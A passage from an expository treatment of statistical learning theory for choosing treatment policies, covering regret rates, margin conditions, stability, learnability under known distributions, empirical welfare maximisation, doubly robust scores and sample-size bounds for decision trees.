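The bound 2R covers the largest error over all policies, but regret can be much lower for some payoffs. Suppose the payoff is 1 − (w − v)², where w is the dose and v is the patient's ideal dose, and the policies are monotone functions of one characteristic. The largest error is then of order n^(−1/2), while the best attainable regret is of order n^(−2/3).

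Robert Fano's inequality gives the lower bound. If one of M populations is picked at random, any guess at which one it is will be wrong with probability at least

1 − (nI + ln 2)/ln M,

where I limits the information per observation. More precisely, I is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between two of the populations, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

To apply this, suppose each ideal dose is 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is a monotone function f of the characteristic. The best policy is then w = f, and any other policy's regret is its squared distance from f. Divide the characteristic's range into m intervals, and let f take one of two neighbouring values, of order 1/m apart, on each interval. We can choose exponentially many (in m) of these functions so that any two are a distance of order 1/m apart, which makes ln M of order m. Their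 populations are so similar that I is of order 1/m². The learner cannot identify the right function until n/m² reaches the order of m, so we can take m of order n^(1/3). A learner that fails to identify it has regret of order 1/m², or n^(−2/3).

This construction needs a packing whose members are all close together. Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron showed in 1999 that the entropy of the whole class is often enough. If N(ε) balls cover the class, the sample carries at most roughly H(ε) + nε² of information about which member is the true one, where H(ε) = ln N(ε) is the entropy. The two terms are equal when nε² = H(ε), and a packing at a somewhat smaller radius has too many members to tell apart using the sample. With entropy ε^(−p), this gives a lower bound of order ε² = n^(−2/(2+p)), which is again n^(−2/3) for p = 1.

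### Localisation

The matching upper bound comes from localisation, which measures errors only among policies close to the best one. Ding, Li and Xue (2025) explain in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* that most members of a class have almost no chance of ranking first in the sample, so the bound can leave out their errors.

In the dosing problem, a policy at distance r from the best one has a regret of at least r², because the average of two monotone functions is also monotone. When we compare only policies within distance r, the entropy integral has an upper limit of order r instead of 1. For p below 2, the error in comparing a policy with the best one is then of order r^(1−p/2)/√n. A policy can have the highest estimated value only if this error is at least as large as its regret. Setting r² equal to the error gives r² = n^(−2/(2+p)), so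 halving regret takes 2.8 times as much data when p = 1.

Averaging policies is essential here. Suppose the space contains only two policies, dose 0 for everyone and dose 1 for everyone, and each is ideal for about half the patients. Although the two policies are far apart, choosing between them leaves a regret of order n^(−1/2) in the worst case. Giving everyone a dose of ½ yields an average reward of ¾, compared with about ½ for either policy in the space. Rakhlin and colleagues use such mixtures to attain a rate of n^(−2/(2+p)) in any class with p below 2. They divide the class into cells, use fresh data to find the best policy in each cell, and combine these policies using a third part of the sample. The combined policy may lie outside the policy space, which would rule it out for a health service with a fixed list of permitted rules.

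### When few people have effects near zero

For yes-or-no treatments, a similar improvement is possible if few people have effects close to zero. Let τ(x) be the average effect of treatment on people with characteristics x. The margin condition with exponent α requires that, for some constant C and every small t,

P(|τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α.

If average effects are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a share t of people has average effects within t of zero, so α = 1. A larger α means fewer people have average effects close to zero.

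Suppose the policy space has finite VC dimension and contains the best possible rule, which treats exactly those people with positive effects. If another policy differs from this rule for a share q of people, the margin condition implies that at most half of them have effects smaller in magnitude than about q^(1/α). Each of the others loses at least that much under the other policy, so its regret is at least of order q^(1+1/α).

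The two policies have the same payoffs except on that share q, so the error in comparing them is only of order √(q/n), ignoring logarithms and the VC dimension. A policy that comes top must therefore satisfy q^(1+1/α) ≤ √(q/n), up to a constant. Solving for q gives n^(−α/(2+α)), and regret is of order

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

With α = 0, the condition imposes no restriction, and regret falls at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). With α = 1, the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving regret takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 4. As α grows, the rate approaches n^(−1), at which doubling the sample halves regret. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that choosing the policy with the highest average score still achieves the optimal rate under these extra assumptions.

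Localisation can also proceed in rounds. Suppose every effect is at least ½ in size and n = 10,000, and ignore constants. The ordinary bound on regret is 0.01, so the chosen policy treats at most 2 per cent of people differently from the best one. The comparison error for those people is √(0.02/10,000), or 0.0014, which becomes the new bound on regret. Repeating the step lowers the bound to 0.0005 and then 0.0003, and it converges to 0.0002.

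These rates can fail if the policy space does not contain the best rule. Suppose x is uniform on [0,1] and the service must choose a cutoff and treat everyone above it. Treatment harms people below 0.4, helps those between 0.4 and 0.5, harms those between 0.5 and 0.6, and helps everyone above 0.6. If every effect has size ½, the cutoffs 0.4 and 0.6 have equal values, because the gains and losses between them cancel. A small change in one group's effect would make one cutoff better than the other, depending on the direction of the change. Detecting that change is as hard as comparing any two policies of similar value, so regret is again of order n^(−1/2), although nobody has an effect near zero. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) looks for fast rates without the standard margin condition, starting from policies that may decline to decide about some people.

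The service also can't use the margin condition to choose a sample size unless it knows α and C before the trial. Without those values, the guarantee must still cover populations in which many people have effects near zero.

A faster rate for one fixed population is an even weaker result. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017), by Luedtke and Chambaz, proves that regret can fall faster than n^(−1/2) for a fixed population. This does not contradict the n^(−1/2) lower bound, because the sample size at which the faster decline begins depends on the population. For example, if two policies differ in value by 0.1 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits expected regret to 0.0007 with 1,000 patients and to less than 0.00001 with 2,000. If they differ by only 0.01, 1,000 patients are far too few to tell them apart reliably. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in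 Adaptive Experiments* (2026) extends Luedtke and Chambaz's approach to experiments that change their treatment probabilities as data arrive. Its proof first shows that regret vanishes, then that the chosen policy approaches the set of best policies, and finally that regret must fall faster.

### Very large policy spaces

Localisation helps little when p is above 2, because the finest steps then dominate the entropy integral and lowering its upper limit does not remove them.

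For some of these classes, choosing the policy with the highest average score is no longer the best method. In the dosing problem with five characteristics, suppose the average ideal dose is a Lipschitz function of them. The general bound for the top-scoring policy is of order n^(−1/5). A learner that searches only a finite packing at radius n^(−1/7) can attain n^(−2/7), so halving regret takes about 11 times as much data instead of 32. The packing leaves out policies that differ only in fine detail, which the sample could not distinguish. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (Han, 2019) recounts an example by Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart in which searching an entire class actually gives the slower rate.

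If the average ideal dose lies outside the class, the packing loses this advantage. For p above 2, Rakhlin and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of n^(−1/p) and a lower bound of n^(−1/(p−1)) for learners that may choose a policy outside the class. With p = 5, halving regret takes between 16 and 32 times as much data, and they left the exact rate open.

Han proves that yes-or-no rules can avoid the slower rate. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose five measurements fall in some convex region, and patients are spread evenly over a ball. In root-mean-square distance, these rules have p = 4, so Dudley's integral gives n^(−1/4). But two yes-or-no rules at distance η disagree on only a fraction η² of patients, so the error from stopping at radius η is of order η², not η. Balancing η² against the last step's contribution to the bound gives n^(−2/(p+2)), or n^(−1/3), so halving the bound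 takes 8 times as much data instead of 16.

This rate is optimal even if every effect is far from zero, so the margin condition does not improve it further. The rate depends on how patients are distributed. Convex regions can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite and no single sample size works for every population.

Another way to use a large policy space is to enlarge it as data accumulate. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) lets the VC dimension d grow with the sample size n, provided it grows no faster than some power of n below ½. If d grows as n^0.4, then √(d/n) falls as n^(−0.3), and halving the bound takes about ten times as much data. In return, the service chooses from, and is measured against, a better and better list of policies, so its regret may fall more slowly while the value of its chosen policy rises faster.

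## Is the entropy condition necessary?

The entropy growth condition is necessary for some kinds of payoff but not for others. If the payoff depends only on whether a yes-or-no policy matched the right action, or on how far a forecast was from the outcome, a policy space that fails the condition is not learnable. With other payoffs, or when the learner already knows how patients' characteristics are distributed, the learner may be able to choose well even though many sample averages are badly wrong.

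### Payoffs for which it is necessary

The entropy condition is necessary for the clinic's matching payoffs, because earlier results show that a policy space that fails it has infinite VC dimension and that no such space is learnable. Knowing that a perfect policy exists would not help the clinic, because one exists in every population used in the coin-toss proof.

The condition is also necessary in the health service's trial. Suppose the right treatment always leads to an outcome of 1 and the wrong one to 0. Each trial patient's outcome then shows which treatment was right for her, and a policy's value is again the share of patients for whom it chooses the right treatment.

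Now suppose a policy forecasts each patient's chance of recovery. The result is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and the payoff is 1 minus the squared difference between forecast and result. Alon and colleagues proved that a space of such policies is learnable exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, which is equivalent to the entropy growth condition.

The condition is necessary. Suppose the dimension is infinite at scale s. The space then shatters a set of d types at that scale, with d far larger than n. Suppose also that these types are equally common, that one of the 2^d patterns is drawn at random, and that the true chances of recovery are the forecasts of the policy that produces it. Each type's true chance is then at least s above or at least s below that type's target. The n results carry at most n bits, so for most types the two cases remain almost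 equally likely. Any forecast is at least s from the truth in one of them, so expected regret is at least about s²/2. At s = 0.1, this bound is 0.005, and more data cannot reduce it. Alon and colleagues credit Bartlett, Long and Williamson with the corresponding result for absolute errors.

The result for matching payoffs does not extend to infinitely many actions. Suppose each policy gives some set of types a special drug that no other policy uses, and gives the rest a standard drug. If the standard drug is right for everyone, a policy that gives it only to the types in the sample is right for every sampled patient but may be wrong for almost everyone else. The clinic can still learn. It lists the policies whose special drug was right for at least one sampled patient, adds the policy of giving everyone the standard drug, and compares these on fresh data. If a policy is not on the list, its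 special drug is probably right for hardly anyone, so the policy can't be much better than giving everyone the standard drug. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) mentions learning with many classes as a setting where uniform convergence does not characterise learnability.

### A treatment that never harms

Suppose the policy space contains all yes-or-no treatment rules, treating a patient yields a benefit between 0 and 1, and leaving her untreated yields 0. Treating everyone is then optimal in every population, so a learning rule that ignores the data and treats everyone has zero regret. Yet the entropy of the payoff class is as large as possible, because on n patients of different types who would each gain 1, the policies produce all 2^n patterns of 0s and 1s.

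Choosing the policy with the best sample average can still go wrong here, because "treat everyone" ties with "treat only the types in the sample". The second policy may leave almost the whole population untreated.

According to Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Vladimir Vapnik regarded problems with a policy that beats all others on every observation as trivial. He excluded them by requiring more of sample averages. For every threshold, the highest sample average among policies with values at or below it must approach the highest value among those policies as the sample grows. Vapnik proved that this holds exactly when the largest amount by which any sample average overstates its policy's value tends to zero. His result suggested that, outside trivial cases, choosing by sample average requires uniform convergence.

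### Learning without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found learnable problems in which uniform convergence fails and no policy beats all the others. In one of them, restated here, a policy sets infinitely many dials h₁, h₂, …, whose squares add up to at most 1. Each patient has an ideal setting xᵢ for every dial, but only some dials affect her. The policy's loss on her is

√Σ αᵢ(hᵢ − xᵢ)²,

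where αᵢ is 1 if dial i affects her and 0 if it does not.

Suppose every ideal setting is 0, and each dial affects each patient with probability ½, independently. Setting all dials to 0 then loses nothing. In a sample of n patients, any given dial affects nobody with probability 2^(−n), so among infinitely many dials there is almost surely one that affects nobody. Setting that dial to 1 and the rest to 0 also loses nothing in the sample, but it loses ½ on average in the population. The largest error is therefore at least ½ however large the sample, and a policy that does best in the sample can have a regret of ½. The same problem can arise with finitely many dials. With ten patients and 1,024 dials, there is a 63 per cent chance that some dial affects nobody in the sample.

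The learner can avoid this by choosing the policy that minimizes the average sample loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared settings. This works whenever the loss is convex in the settings and differs between two policies by at most L times the distance between them. In the example, L is 1.

The proof compares the policies chosen before and after one patient in the sample is replaced. Let r be the distance between them. Because of the penalty, the second policy's total on the original sample is at least λr²/2 above the minimum. But the second policy has the lowest total on the new sample, and replacing one patient changes the difference between the two policies' totals by at most 2Lr/n. So λr²/2 ≤ 2Lr/n, which means r is at most 4L/(λn), and nobody's loss changes by more than 4L²/(λn).

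A sampled patient's loss is therefore close to what it would have been if the learner had chosen the policy without seeing her. In that case, her expected loss would equal the policy's expected loss in the population. So, on average, the sample understates the chosen policy's loss by at most 4L²/(λn). The penalty costs at most another λ/2, because that is the most it can add to the best policy's total. Expected regret is thus at most

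λ/2 + 4L²/(λn),

which is smallest at λ = L√(8/n), where it equals L√(8/n). With 10,000 patients and L = 1, the bound is 0.028, however many dials there are.

The penalty does not work by shrinking the policy space. Even if we allow only policies with ‖h‖ ≤ r, an overlooked dial can cause an error of r/2, however large the sample. No single r suits every population either. It must be close to 0 to rule out bad choices when all ideal settings are 0, but close to 1 when everyone's ideal is h₁ = 1.

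Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also include the penalty in the loss, with a fixed λ. Choosing the policy that does best on the sample is then enough to learn, although the largest error is still at least ½. The problem is not trivial, because the best policy depends on the ideal settings, but it fails Vapnik's stricter requirement.

### Stability in place of uniform convergence

The proof for the dials relies on stability. A learning rule is stable if replacing one observation has little effect on the payoff of the policy it chooses. More precisely, the change in payoff on any case, averaged over which of the n observations we replace, must be below a bound that tends to zero as n grows. For bounded payoffs, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable rule chooses policies whose average payoff on the sample approaches the best possible as the sample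 grows, at a rate that holds for every population.

Stability is sufficient for learning because it keeps the chosen policy's sample average close to its value. Conversely, any rule that learns can be made stable by applying it to only √n of the n observations. With 10,000 patients, the new rule uses 100. Replacing any of the other 9,900 does not change the chosen policy, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing one patient changes the payoff by at most 0.01 on average across all 10,000. The new rule still learns because √n also grows without limit.

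It remains to show that the new rule comes close to the best sample average. The proof treats the sample as a population. A rule that learns on every population must also learn on this one, so from a small random subsample it can find a policy whose average over the whole sample is nearly the best. That average is also close to the policy's true value, because the rule chose the policy without using most of the sample. In a learnable problem, the best sample average is therefore close to the best attainable value, even if some policies' sample averages are far from their own values. The new rule, which uses √n observations, chooses a policy whose value and sample average are both close to the best attainable value.

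Stability is harder to check than entropy, which we can calculate from the payoff class alone. To prove a problem learnable through stability, we have to find a suitable rule, and to prove it unlearnable, we have to show that none exists.

### When the distribution of characteristics is known

A health service may know from its registers how age and blood pressure are distributed, even if it doesn't know whom to treat. For this case, Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved, in work published in full in 1991, that a space of yes-or-no rules is learnable under a known distribution exactly when, for every positive radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space, with distance measured under that distribution.

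Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, states their sample sizes for the case in which some policy is perfect. Let N(q) be the number of balls needed if each policy may disagree with the centre of its ball on less than a share q of patients. A sample larger than

(32/c) · ln(N(c/2)/(1 − κ))

is enough if the learner chooses the centre with the fewest mistakes. A sample smaller than log₂(κN(2c)) is too small for any rule. The reason is that n yes-or-no results form at most 2^n patterns, so on a given set of patients a learning rule can return at most 2^n policies. If no policy is perfect, the learner can still treat the centres as a finite list and apply the formula for finite lists.

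Sample entropy can be as large as possible in such a problem, as it is for the earlier space of policies that treat everyone except patients at finitely many exact temperatures. If the known distribution is continuous, one ball covers this whole space and all its policies have the same value, so any choice has zero regret.

Kulkarni gives a similar example in which a clinic can choose a bad policy. Suppose x is uniform on [0,1], and each policy treats either everyone or only patients at finitely many exact values of x. If antibiotics are right for everyone, a policy that treats only the exact values in the sample makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong for almost the whole population, so its regret is 1. A clinic that knows x is uniform can avoid choosing such a policy by comparing only "treat nobody" and "treat everyone", the centres of two balls that cover the policy space. For a tolerance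 of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95, the formula for finite lists shows that about 3,500 patients are enough, whether or not a perfect policy exists.

### When several distributions are possible

A similar condition is necessary when the learner knows only that the distribution belongs to some family. At each radius, one finite number of balls must be enough for every distribution in the family, because the lower bound on the sample size applies to each distribution. Benedek and Itai conjectured that this condition is also sufficient, but *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability* (Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues, 1994) gives a counterexample.

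Hopkins and colleagues give a similar construction. Suppose each patient has infinitely many test results, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and policy j treats a patient if her j-th result is 0. In population i, the i-th result is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. Every other result j is 0 or 1 with probability εⱼ each, and otherwise 2, where εⱼ = 1/log₂(j + 255). These probabilities start at ⅛ and fall very slowly.

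In every population, the policies with large j, apart from policy i, treat few patients and so nearly agree. About a million balls are enough to cover the family so that each policy disagrees with the centre of its ball on at most 10 per cent of patients. This holds for every i, so the family passes the proposed test.

Suppose policy i is right for everyone in population i, and the clinic has to find i. It can look for a test whose result was 0 for every sampled patient who needed treatment and 1 for every other sampled patient. Test i fits this pattern, but each irrelevant test j also fits it by chance with probability εⱼⁿ. Because εⱼ falls so slowly, these probabilities add up to infinity for every n, so infinitely many irrelevant tests almost surely fit. With five patients, about two of the first ten million tests are expected to fit by chance.

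To keep the clinic from gaining by favouring tests with low numbers, Hopkins and colleagues pick i at random from a large finite range, with probability proportional to εᵢⁿ. All the passing tests in the range are then equally likely to be the right one. If the range is large enough, at least two tests pass with probability at least ½, and when they do, the clinic picks a wrong one at least half the time. Its regret is therefore ½ with probability at least ¼. If εⱼ fell as fast as 1/j, the expected number of wrong tests that pass would tend to zero as n grew.

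*Learning decision rules for pattern classification under a family of probability measures* shows that the test does suffice when the family is compact or includes every distribution within some fixed total variation distance of one member. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the second case, Kulkarni proves that the space is learnable only if its VC dimension is finite, the same requirement as when nothing is known about the distribution. For example, suppose 99 per cent of patients come from a known distribution and the rest could come from any distribution. If the space has infinite VC dimension, the clinic may be able to meet a tolerance of 0.05, but it can't meet every smaller one.

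Could another measure of size decide learnability for all families? Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, prove that no single number can set the sample size for these problems as the VC dimension does for unrestricted distributions. Suppose a whole-number dimension did so, and let b_d(k) be the sample size that dimension d guarantees to be enough at tolerance 1/k, with the confidence fixed. Define

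g(k) = 1 + max(b₁(k), …, b_k(k)).

For every d, g(k) is larger than b_d(k) whenever k ≥ d. The sample sizes that learnable problems of this kind need can grow arbitrarily fast as the tolerance shrinks, so some learnable problem needs more than g(k) patients at every sufficiently small tolerance 1/k. Whatever the value of d, b_d(k) patients are therefore too few for that problem once k is large enough.

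This proof does not rule out a separate dimension for each tolerance, just as the fat-shattering dimension depends on scale. *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2026) shows that, for the related task of estimating a probability distribution, no such combinatorial dimension determines which classes are learnable.

### A problem that set theory leaves undecided

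In 2019, Shai Ben-David and four co-authors published a learning problem that can't be proved learnable or unlearnable from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. In the clinic version of the problem, everyone benefits from treatment, but each policy can treat patients at only finitely many exact temperatures. The payoff is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Only finitely many temperatures occur in the population, but the clinic doesn't know which ones or how many. Some policy therefore treats everyone, so the best attainable value is 1.

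If temperatures were whole numbers from 0 upwards, the clinic could treat patients at every temperature up to the largest in its sample. A new patient is equally likely to hold any rank among n + 1 patients, so the probability that her temperature exceeds all n earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1), and so is the expected regret.

This rule fails for real numbers, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive temperature. A different ordering would help, and one exists if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In that ordering, the temperatures before any given temperature z can be written as a list, with a first entry, a second and so on.

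The clinic can then find the sampled temperature z that comes last in this ordering, and the sampled temperature w that comes last on z's list. It treats z and every temperature on the list up to and including w. This set is finite and contains the whole sample, but it depends on only two observations. If the set for a given pair leaves more than a share c of the population untreated, the other n − 2 observations all fall inside it with probability at most (1 − c)^(n−2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so by the union bound 265 patients are enough for a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95. The proof that the ordering exists gives no way to compute it, so this learning rule is a mathematical function but not a usable algorithm.

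Ben-David and his co-authors proved that the problem is learnable exactly when only finitely many sizes of infinite set are smaller than the set of real numbers. Results that go back to Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen show that ZFC, if consistent, allows the number of such sizes to be either finite or infinite.

The example shows that no dimension of finite character can be proved in ZFC to decide learnability in general. As Lechner and Ben-David explain, a dimension has finite character if finitely many points and policies are always enough to demonstrate that it is at least d. The VC dimension has this property, since d points and 2^d policies are enough. Finitely many policies can form the same patterns on finitely many temperatures whether the temperatures are whole numbers or real numbers, so a dimension based on such patterns has the same value in both problems. The whole-number problem is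 learnable, so if ZFC could prove that the dimension decides learnability, it could also prove that the real-number problem is learnable, which it cannot. Stability avoids this limit because it requires a suitable learning rule to exist, and ZFC does not settle whether one exists for the real-number problem.

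## How much data does a treatment rule need?

Learning a treatment rule with average regret c requires a sample of order d/c², where d is the VC dimension of the policy space. The constant multiplying d/c² is lowest when a coin toss decides who receives treatment, and it rises when one of the options is rare for a sizeable group of patients.

### Scores when one option is rare

In the health service's trial, every patient had a probability of one half of receiving treatment. In other trials, and in ordinary medical records, this probability, called the propensity score e(x), may depend on a patient's characteristics x. A patient with outcome y adds y/e(x) to a policy's score if the policy prescribes treatment and she received it, y/(1 − e(x)) if the policy prescribes no treatment and she received none, and nothing otherwise.

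Dividing by the probability makes up for the zeros, as doubling did in the coin-toss trial. If the policy prescribes treatment for everyone with characteristics x, their average score is therefore the average outcome of those who received it. This equals what the policy would achieve for the whole group if the treated patients were typical of it. This condition, called unconfoundedness, means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment does not depend on how they would fare with or without it. A randomised trial guarantees this, but it can fail in medical records, for example if doctors gave a drug mainly to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty.

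The scores also require overlap, meaning that e(x) always lies between some q > 0 and 1 − q. With outcomes between 0 and 1, scores can be as high as 1/q, so the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to 1/q². For 100 policies, a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95, it rises from 26,500 patients at q = 0.5 to 2.65 million at q = 0.05. If some group never received one of the options, collecting more of the same data cannot show how that option would work for them.

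### Empirical welfare maximisation

Kitagawa and Tetenov call the method of choosing the policy with the highest average score empirical welfare maximisation. They prove that its expected regret is at most

C₁ · (M/q) · √(d/n),

where M is the length of the range of outcomes and C₁ is a constant that is the same for all problems. No learning rule can guarantee less than about 0.03 · M · √(d/n) once n is at least 16d, even if it may choose policies outside the space.

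The method also works when a limited budget allows only a share of the population to be treated. If a policy selects more people than that, Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that a lottery among those selected determines who gets treatment. They choose the policy with the highest estimated value after this rationing, and regret still falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2).

Adding the same constant to every outcome can change which policy scores highest. Suppose every outcome in the coin-toss trial is 1. All policies are equally good, but a policy's average score is twice the share of patients who happened to receive what it prescribes, so the policy that best matches the coin tosses wins. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore subtract the average outcome before weighting. In their simulations, this never did much worse than the original method and did much better when average outcomes were far from zero.

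Centring the outcomes also leads to a bound with no unknown constants. Subtracting ½ from each outcome y puts it between −½ and ½. If p is the probability of the option that a patient received, her score is (y − ½)/p if the policy chooses that option and 0 if not. This score is the sum of two terms. The first is (y − ½)/(2p), and the second is (y − ½)/(2p) if the policy chooses that option and −(y − ½)/(2p) if not. The first term is the same for every policy, so it contributes nothing to the random-sign average.

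The other part is never larger than 1/(4p) in size. Since p is e(x) for a share e(x) of patients and 1 − e(x) for the others, the average of 1/p² is

1/e(x) + 1/(1 − e(x)) = 1/(e(x)(1 − e(x))).

Let A be the average of this quantity over the population, and let N be the largest number of treatment patterns that the policy space produces on n patients. Massart's lemma then gives

expected regret ≤ √(A · ln N/(2n)).

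A is 4 if treatment is assigned by coin toss and about 21 if everyone has a 5 per cent chance of treatment. For a list of 100 policies and an average regret of 0.05, about 3,700 patients are enough with the coin toss and 19,400 with the 5 per cent chance. The sample grows about fivefold rather than a hundredfold because a small treatment probability rarely produces a large score. If one patient in a hundred has a 5 per cent chance and the rest are assigned by coin toss, A is 4.17, so the service needs only 4 per cent more patients than with a coin toss for everyone.

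### The job-training data

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to an experiment under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which offered training and job-search help to a random two thirds of applicants. Their policies set eligibility based on years of education and the previous year's earnings. The outcome is total earnings over the next 30 months, with or without deducting an average cost of $774 for each person assigned to the programme. Their 2017 working paper, which uses data on 11,204 adults, estimates the following gains per member of the population, compared with offering the programme to nobody.

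| Policy | Share eligible, no cost | Gain, no cost | Share eligible, after cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
| Best pair of thresholds | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Treat where a flexible regression predicts a gain | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

These estimates are imprecise. For the best linear rule, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $592 to $2,225 without the cost and from −$107 to $1,532 with it. The flexible regression has the highest estimates, but it can also fit chance patterns in the sample most closely, and its patchwork of eligible groups would be hard to administer.

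Ordinary linear regression would also yield a linear rule, but a different one. It predicts larger gains for people with higher previous earnings, while the best linear rule favours those with lower earnings. If the regression equation is wrong, its rule can remain worse than the best linear rule however large the sample, whereas empirical welfare maximisation approaches the best linear rule as the sample grows.

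The worst-case guarantee is weak here. Linear rules on two characteristics have VC dimension 3 and produce at most n² − n + 2 patterns, and A is 4.5 when two thirds receive the offer. The counting bound is then about 6 per cent of the range of outcomes. If earnings ranged from zero to $100,000, the bound would be $6,100, more than four times the estimated gain from the best linear rule.

The 2018 published version of Kitagawa and Tetenov's article uses a smaller sample, of 9,223 people, according to *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025). Two later papers cite it as finding that the best linear rule gains $1,180 per person before costs and $404 after costs. These figures cannot both be right for that rule. *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025) reports that the rule with the $1,180 gain makes 96 per cent of people eligible. That rule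 would cost $743 per person and leave a gain of $437, so the best rule after costs must gain at least $437. The $1,180 and $404 figures differ by almost exactly the full cost of treatment, which suggests that both are for the policy of treating everyone.

The other paper, *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025), estimates that the best linear rule gains $1,285 per person, compared with $1,247 for treating everyone. After costs, the gains are $533 and $473. Targeting therefore adds only $38 per person before costs or $60 after, compared with $251 or $327 in the working paper. The case for offering the programme is thus much stronger than the case for any particular way of restricting it. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that risk-averse and risk-neutral planners would choose essentially the same rule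 on data from this experiment.

### When the treatment probabilities are unknown

When the data come from records of ordinary practice, the service has to estimate the treatment probabilities e(x). Kitagawa and Tetenov show that empirical welfare maximisation still works with estimated probabilities, but their bound on regret then falls no faster than the estimation error. If that error shrinks as n^(−1/4), halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, instead of the four times needed when e(x) is known.

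Athey and Wager avoid this loss by combining the estimated probability ê(x) with a forecast m̂(x) of the outcome under treatment. A patient's score for being treated is m̂(x) + (y − m̂(x))/ê(x) if she received treatment and m̂(x) if she did not. If m(x) is the true average outcome under treatment, the expected score is

m̂(x) + (e(x)/ê(x)) · (m(x) − m̂(x)),

which differs from m(x) by

(m(x) − m̂(x)) · (e(x)/ê(x) − 1).

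The combined score's average error is the product of two errors, one from the estimated probability and one from the forecast. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate 0.4, while the true average outcome is 0.60 and the forecast 0.55. The plain weighted score is then 0.75 on average, which is 0.15 too high, while the combined score is only 0.0125 too high. If either estimate is exactly right, the combined score's average error is zero, which is why statisticians call such scores doubly robust. Athey and Wager score the option of no treatment in the same way, and the difference between the two scores estimates the effect of treating the patient.

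If the errors of two estimates each shrink a little faster than n^(−1/4), the product of those errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so it does not slow the fall in regret. Athey and Wager prove that this holds for all policies at once, provided that each patient's score uses estimates from other patients' data. They divide the records into several parts and, for each part, estimate the probabilities and forecasts from all the others, so a patient's own outcome cannot influence the forecast used in her score.

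Their bound on expected regret depends on the variance of the scores instead of their range. When treatment effects are small, it is

60 · √(S · d/n), where S is the average of σ²(x)/(e(x)(1 − e(x))),

and σ²(x) is the variance of outcomes that the characteristics do not explain. This makes the method useful even in a trial with known probabilities. If good forecasts remove half of the variance, half as many patients give the same bound. For small effects and normally distributed errors, Athey and Wager also prove a lower bound of 0.33 · √(S · d/n). Both results hold only in the limit of large samples.

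The VC dimension may again grow with the sample size n, but no faster than n^β for some β below ½, and no faster than the squared estimation errors shrink. Each extra level roughly doubles the VC dimension of decision trees, so it requires more than four times as many patients. When the treatment probabilities are known, Kitagawa and Tetenov need only an exponent below 1, so an extra level requires a little more than twice as many.

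### Depth-two trees on ten characteristics

Suppose the health service tosses a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and its policies are decision trees of depth 2 on ten characteristics.

The n patients can be split in at most 10(n − 1) ways by a single question. A tree uses one of these splits at the top. In each of its two branches, it then treats everyone, treats nobody or applies one of the splits in either direction. The trees therefore produce at most

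10(n − 1) · (20(n − 1) + 2)²

patterns. For 26 patients this is about 63 million, which is less than 2^26, so the VC dimension is at most 25.

It is also at least 12. Six patients can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and each of the ten characteristics can supply one of these divisions. The same characteristics can also separate every single patient and every pair from the rest, so trees with one question can shatter six patients. Trees whose first question separates two such sets of six can shatter all twelve.

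| Bound on expected regret | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa and Tetenov, lower, d = 12 | 0.003 | 0.001 | Every constant |
| Counting patterns, upper | 0.24 | 0.08 | Every constant |
| Kitagawa and Tetenov, upper | – | – | C₁ has no stated value |
| Athey and Wager, lower, d = 12, S = 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Constant 0.33, large samples only |
| Athey and Wager, upper, d = 25, S = 1 | above 1 | above 1 | Constant 60, large samples only |

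The missing constant C₁ depends on a constant K in a textbook bound on covering numbers. If K were 1, C₁ would be about 78, and the bound containing C₁ would exceed 5 even with 10,000 patients and d = 12. The counting bound is more useful for choosing a sample size. It shows that about 31,500 patients are enough for an average regret of 0.05. With 10,000 patients, the best possible guarantee is between 0.001 and 0.08.

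If the service had to estimate the treatment probabilities, it would have no comparable figure for either sample size. The estimation error disappears only as the sample grows without bound, and its size in a finite sample depends on how hard the probabilities and outcomes are to predict.

### More than two treatments

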